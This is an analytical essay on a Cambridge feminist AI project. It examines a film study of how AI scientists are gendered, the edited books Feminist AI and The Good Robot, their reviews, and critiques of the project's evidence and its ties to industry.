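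In *Who Makes AI?*, an illustrated report on the same study, Cave, Dihal and colleagues explain that they started with 1,413 films, chosen for their revenue or prizes. Barker, in *How do you picture AI scientists?*, adds that they defined AI as autonomous technology, which included *Metropolis* but excluded Frankenstein's monster. They determined characters' gender from pronouns, and directors' gender from how they presented themselves at the time of the film. The rule for directors matters because Lana and Lilly Wachowski, who made the *Matrix* trilogy, are transgender women who presented as men when those films came out. If the researchers had used the Wachowskis' present gender, they would have counted several films as directed entirely by women.

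The 116 "individuals" are not all human. The male total of 107 includes ten robots, aliens, animals or AIs, and nine companies run by men. The nine women include an alien from *Transformers: The Last Knight* and an emoji who leads a company in *The Emoji Movie*. Counting only human characters leaves 7 women out of 95, or 7 per cent, so the non-human entries hardly change the result.

The authors compare the films with the real workforce, where they report that 22 per cent of AI professionals are women. At that rate, about 26 of the 116 would be women, nearly three times as many as there are. The comparison is a little unfair to the older films, since the 22 per cent is a recent figure and there was no AI profession in 1920. Comparing each decade's films with that decade's workforce would be fairer. Still, no woman in the sample created an AI until Frau Farbissina did in *Austin Powers* in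 1997.

The study also classed 38 of the scientists, or a third, as geniuses, and 14 as child prodigies. Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man*, designs a circuit board at four, graduates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology at 17, and later solves time travel in one night. The authors stress that 37 of the 38 geniuses were male. But 92 per cent of all the scientists were male, so about 35 of the geniuses would have been male if films had portrayed men and women as geniuses at the same rate. The figures show that films often portray AI scientists as geniuses, but they are weak evidence that films reserve genius for men.

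With only nine women, classifying even one differently changes the percentages considerably. The report states that three of the nine sacrifice themselves or die for the plot. In a March 2023 blog post, also called *Who Makes AI?*, Cave, Dihal and colleagues count four, raising the share from 33 to 44 per cent. They add Evelyn Caster of *Transcendence*, who sacrifices herself to shut down an AI copy of her husband.

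### Do these films put women off AI?

The authors counted characters and did not test how the films affect viewers. In their report, they wrote that portraying AI scientists as geniuses "may discourage" women's career aspirations. The later blog post described the shortage of women on screen and the antisocial male geniuses as "likely to be discouraging women from entering the profession". The University of Cambridge gave its press release an even more confident title, *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, and Barker thought the authors had "again proven that life imitates art".

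Their most memorable evidence is a survey in which 63 per cent of women working in science and technology said that Dana Scully, the scientist in *The X-Files*, was their role model. 21st Century Fox, the company behind the programme, helped produce the survey. The women surveyed were already in these fields, so the results can't show how many women watched Scully and chose other careers, or how many of the scientists would have chosen science without her. The blog post overstated the result by calling Scully "a reason they went into science".

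The authors also cite Steinke (2017), who argues in *Adolescent Girls' STEM Identity Formation and Media Images of STEM Professionals* that popular media have long stereotyped women as less likely to be present, talented or successful in STEM. Steinke notes that some more recent television dramas, such as *CSI*, have shown more women. Script writers may also simply copy the workforce they see, and the authors list real-life inequality among the possible explanations for their count.

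Their argument about genius is stronger. They cite Bian and colleagues (2018), who found that women are less interested in fields that emphasise brilliance. Films that persuade girls that AI is such a field could plausibly put some of them off it. Researchers could test this by showing teenagers films with different kinds of AI scientist and tracking which subjects they then choose.

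## What do the two books argue, and how has the project been received?

Drage and McInerney have also edited two essay collections. Oxford University Press published *Feminist AI*, a long academic volume, in 2023. Bloomsbury published *The Good Robot*, a short illustrated book that grew out of the podcast, in February 2024.

### Feminist AI

The hosts edited *Feminist AI* with Stephen Cave and the political theorist Jude Browne. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes the 21-chapter book as one of the main products of the Gender and Technology Project. The publisher hopes it will be a "touchstone text" for AI researchers who worry about the social effects of their systems, and for students and theorists of gender and technology. Like the hosts, the contributors treat feminism as a project about power in general, so they write about killer robots, racial capitalism and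 autism as well as digital assistants with women's voices.

Chapter 5, "Shuri in the Sea of Dudes", is named after the young inventor in Marvel's *Black Panther* films. In it, Cave, Dihal, Drage and McInerney return to the films in which they had counted AI scientists and ask what sort of person an AI engineer is supposed to be. In their illustrated report on the same research, Cave and colleagues note that a corporation makes the AI in 32 films and the military in ten. They argue that audiences associate both settings with ambition and dominance, and so with men. That may be true, but companies build most advanced AI, so a director who sets the laboratory in one is not necessarily repeating a stereotype.

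They also found that men in these films often build AI to satisfy a private longing. In nine cases a man replaces someone he has lost, in five he makes an ideal lover, and in six he copies himself. They connect this with "womb envy", the idea that men create life in the laboratory because they can't give birth. But Evelyn Caster, one of nine women in the sample, does much the same thing in *Transcendence* when she uploads her dying husband's mind to a computer. One in nine women is a similar rate to nine in 107 male figures, so these numbers don't show that replacing the dead is a particularly male motive.

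In Chapter 12, on charts, Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein reject what they call the false binary of reason and emotion. Designers usually want a chart to look neutral. According to *Subjectivity in Data Visualization*, a course text on the same theme, the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv has called data visualisation "the unempathetic art". Feminists object that the preference for neutrality comes partly from an old stereotype that men reason and women feel.

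*What Role Does Emotion Play in Data Visualization?* (D'Ignazio, 2020) opens with the shooting of twenty young children and six adults at an American school in 2012. A newspaper could draw the victims as a bar 26 units high, or as 26 lines, each as long as one person's life, so that twenty of them were very short. Both charts would be accurate, but the lines would be more upsetting and would contain more information. However, an emotional chart can mislead people about scale. School shootings account for a tiny share of American gun deaths, and a reader who had just seen the lines might think the share was larger.

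Chapter 18, Nyrup, Chu and Falco's *Digital Ageism, Algorithmic Bias and Feminist Critical Theory*, is about older people. Its examples include medical software that diagnoses older patients less accurately and the belief that young people are inevitably better with new technology. According to the abstract, the authors coined the term "digital ageism", but Chu, Nyrup and colleagues had already used it in a journal article, *Digital Ageism* (2022).

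They draw on the philosophers Sally Haslanger and Iris Marion Young to explain the problem as an inequality that reinforces itself. The University of Toronto's *Is AI ageist?* describes the cycle simply. Developers design apps without older people in mind, so older people don't use them. The developers then have little data about older users, so their next products suit older people no better. The argument is useful because a researcher could measure each step, and a hospital could ask a supplier for its error rate among patients over 75. Collecting more data from older patients might also fix much of the problem, though other contributors distrust this kind of debiasing through ordinary engineering.

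### Does AI produce what it claims to recognise?

Drage wrote chapter 16, "AI that Matters", with the media scholar Federica Frabetti. They use performativity, as Butler and the physicist and philosopher Karen Barad define it, to argue that AI systems help produce what they supposedly recognise. In related research they applied the idea to Dataminr, a company whose software detects events in real time and alerts customers, who have included police forces.

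Somebody at such a company has to decide how unusual a gathering must be before the software reports it. Suppose sixty people meet in a park to remember a friend whom the police shot, and the software reports a possible protest. Officers arrive, the mourners get angry, and by evening they are protesting. Anyone who checks the alert against what happened will conclude that the software was right, even though the alert helped cause the protest.

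This is a good account of systems that people react to, but it is less convincing for AI in general, since a program that finds a broken wrist on an X-ray doesn't cause the fracture. It also doesn't establish how often police software creates the protests it reports.

Drage and Frabetti's paper sets out a theoretical framework. But Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence states in *Gender and AI* that the research "demonstrated" that Dataminr, when used by police, is more likely to flag a group of Black and Brown people as a potentially dangerous protest. Demonstrating that would require comparing the alerts for similar gatherings of people of different races.

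### What the academic reviewers thought

Johnson (2025), of Linköping University in Sweden, called the collection "a true tour de force" in a review also titled *Feminist AI*. Johnson liked its mixture of disciplines and thought the authors' shared attention to power held it together. Johnson also praised the book's sense of history. Some contributors have studied gender and technology for decades, and others trace today's face-reading software back to physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from appearance.

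The only weakness Johnson identified was that just chapters 5, 12 and 18 were free to read. The publisher has since made the whole book free. Johnson also hoped the word "feminist" in the title would not scare off colleagues who study technology but think feminist theory has nothing to do with their work.

In another review titled *Feminist AI*, for a University of Texas publication, Harrison sorted the chapters into history, critique and imagination. The imaginative chapters include one in which Neema Iyer and colleagues envision African women having full control over their personal data online. Harrison found no fault with the book and recommended it to people who work in technology as well as to scholars.

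Both reviews are informative about the book's contents, but neither raises a serious objection to any of its arguments. Harrison, for example, repeats the claim that the masculine image of technology "impacts the number of women in STEM today", which the film study did not test. A review by a machine-learning engineer would be more revealing, since the publisher wants engineers to read the book.

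### The Good Robot as a book

McInerney and Drage edited *The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism* and wrote its introduction, but most of the essays are by people they had met through the podcast or their research. Nine of the book's 22 chapters have an author who also wrote for *Feminist AI*. Most chapter titles complete the sentence "Good technology is...", with answers such as "messy" (Jason Edward Lewis), "vulnerable" (Os Keyes) and "free (at least for a moment)" (Frances Negrón-Muntaner).

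The contributors often disagree. In the first chapter Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, calls good technology cooperative. D'Ignazio, who had criticised Google on the podcast, writes that good technology challenges power. In the last chapter the gender theorist Jack Halberstam calls good technology a fantasy.

The most unusual answer is Anne Anlin Cheng's eight-page *Good technology is/not Asian women* (2024). The editors introduce it by explaining "ornamentalism", her term for the way Western culture has treated East Asian women as both people and decorative objects. Cheng writes that the "yellow woman" is "too aestheticized to suffer injury but so aestheticized that she invites injury". McInerney, who is from New Zealand and has Asian heritage, had rarely come across feminist scholarship that addressed her experience so directly.

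Kyoko, the robot servant in the film *Ex Machina*, fits the description. She looks like a young Japanese woman, never speaks, and serves her maker his food. He desires her because she seems human, but feels free to mistreat her because she is a machine. The slash in Cheng's title allows for both the fact that people have imagined the ideal machine as an Asian woman and the fact that no woman is a machine.

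In Cheng's theory, the same woman can't be injured and also invites injury. These ideas are compatible, though together they may seem to explain too much. Someone whom others regard as an ornament is easy to hurt, and onlookers may be slow to call the harm an injury. Psychologists could test this by asking people to judge the same assault on women of different backgrounds.

Ranjit Singh's title, "Good Technology Is Slow (to Scale)", is closer to a rule a company could follow. If a benefits system wrongly rejects one applicant in fifty, a town with a thousand applicants will have twenty angry people, and somebody can fix the fault. In a country with a hundred million applicants, the same fault leaves two million people without money. But following the rule can also do harm. Iyer's example of good technology on the podcast was vaccines, and people die when a working vaccine rolls out slowly.

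In a *Hot Take* about the book, Drage and McInerney discussed why good technology is "always complicit", using everyday examples such as a blood glucose monitor, a water purifier and a pair of knitting needles. The point is reasonable, since the people who mine the metal aren't the ones who profit. But if even knitting needles are complicit, the word doesn't help anyone choose between products, and it is more useful to ask how much harm each one does. The hosts included themselves in the criticism, admitting that the book was on sale at Amazon.

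The two books suit different readers. *Feminist AI* has 432 pages, or about twenty per chapter, and much of it assumes some familiarity with critical theory. *The Good Robot* has 224 pages, 46 illustrations and chapters short enough to read in one brief sitting. It is still not quite a book for general readers, since Bloomsbury's academic imprint published it and a bookseller lists it for higher education. Of the two, only *Feminist AI* is free to download.

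Independent reviews of *The Good Robot* are scarce. *Choice*, an American magazine that reviews books for academic libraries, called it "a marvelous collection of 22 short essays", but that is from the one sentence a bookseller chose to quote. It is much less evidence of the book's reception than the two full reviews of *Feminist AI* provide.

### How far has the project reached?

The podcast had over 55,000 downloads in more than 30 countries by February 2024, according to Gates Cambridge's *Why technology needs feminism* (2024). The scholarship programme supported McInerney's doctorate, so the article is friendly publicity, but the figure is plausible. If there were about sixty episodes by then, they averaged roughly 900 downloads each. That is respectable for an academic podcast, but far more people probably heard about the hosts' work from the BBC's reports on their studies. AIhub, which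 publishes news about AI research, has also posted dozens of episodes, so some people who build AI have had the chance to listen.

There are a few signs that universities outside Cambridge use the podcast and *Feminist AI*. A University of the Arts London resource list includes the podcast, and one reader notes there that an episode on online beauty culture informed their view of how filters push girls towards a feminine, European ideal. The University of Wisconsin–Madison Libraries include *Feminist AI* in a bibliography for feminist teaching, and Johnson thought four of its chapters would be especially useful in the classroom. These listings don't show that teachers assigned the book or that students read it, but the people who made these judgements had no obvious reason to promote the project.

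Drage has spoken at the United Nations, Google DeepMind and the bank NatWest, according to her biography on Machine Ethics. The BBC and a British research council named McInerney a New Generation Thinker in 2023, and she was on a 2022 list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics. These invitations and honours show that organisations wanted to hear from the hosts, but they are weak evidence that anyone did something differently afterwards.

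Evidence of practical influence comes mostly from Cambridge. In *Dr Eleanor Drage*, the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies credits her with helping to resolve ethical problems at an unnamed "major technology multinational" and with helping companies respond to the EU's AI Act. Her investigation with Frabetti is easier to follow up, because the LCFI says it formed the basis of a *Byline Times* article on the British government's purchase and use of Dataminr's software. The article made the matter public, but it doesn't show that the police changed what they buy.

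Drage's first solo book about AI, *What If We Got AI Right?*, came out in July 2026 from Profile Books, a publisher with a much wider readership. The publisher's page carries warm endorsements, which may be sincere, but several aren't independent because they come from people with ties to Drage. Margaret Mitchell and N. Katherine Hayles both contributed to both collections, and Drage makes videos for the journalism organisation that Carole Cadwalladr founded.

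### What do critics say?

AInauten's *What If We Got AI Right? by Eleanor Drage review* summarizes a less positive press review of Drage's book. The reviewer found the book ambitious but thought it "falls short of its promise to provide meaningful answers". AInauten itself valued Drage's plain descriptions of AI, such as treating a "hallucination" as simply an error, because they help customers negotiate with suppliers.

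The complaint about answers is also fair for parts of the wider project, although the hosts have made some specific proposals, such as the disclosure they want from hiring companies. *Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) goes further towards a general method. It adapts Klein and D'Ignazio's seven principles for challenging unequal power in data science to AI research, and proposes two more, on environmental impact and consent. A developer could start with the clear question of whether the people whose photographs are in a training set agreed to be included, but the consent principle leaves open what to do when a million of them can't be traced.

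Another objection comes from within feminism. Sharma's *Insufferable Tools* (2026) criticises the politics of inclusion as "Big Tech Feminism". On this view, companies can hire more women, advertise the fact, and keep building the same things. Sharma's target is wider than the Cambridge project, but some of the criticism could apply to it. The film study counts women, Drage advises companies, and a grant from DeepMind's ethics programme helped to fund Dihal, who co-wrote the study.

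The hosts agree with much of this. The LCFI describes their research as going beyond "doing a head count", and in their paper on hiring tools they accuse companies of buying software instead of dealing with the reasons women leave. The disagreement is over whether to work with the industry. Hayles, in the first chapter of *Feminist AI*, urges feminists to ally with people who already work in AI, many of them men, to influence what the systems are for. Critics outside the industry lack that influence, but those who take a company's money may find it harder to say that a product shouldn't exist.

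In *Feminist AI*, Judy Wajcman and Erin Young question whether fairness can be measured objectively. They have a point, because somebody has to choose what to count. But feminists, like anyone else, need measures to know whether a reform worked. When economists found that a hiring tool put more women on the shortlist than recruiters did, they used a crude measure but still learned something that a close reading of the company's website could not have shown them. A sensible answer is to use several measures and explain who chose them, which is compatible with most of what Wajcman and Young say.

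McInerney and Drage's latest joint book, *Reprogram*, seems partly designed to meet the demand for something practical. Its publisher promises examples of people already changing the industry, including computer scientists who program "beyond the gender binary" and union members who resist large technology companies. Such examples could show that change is possible. To persuade a sceptical manager, the book would also need to show what happened to the products and whether their users were better off.
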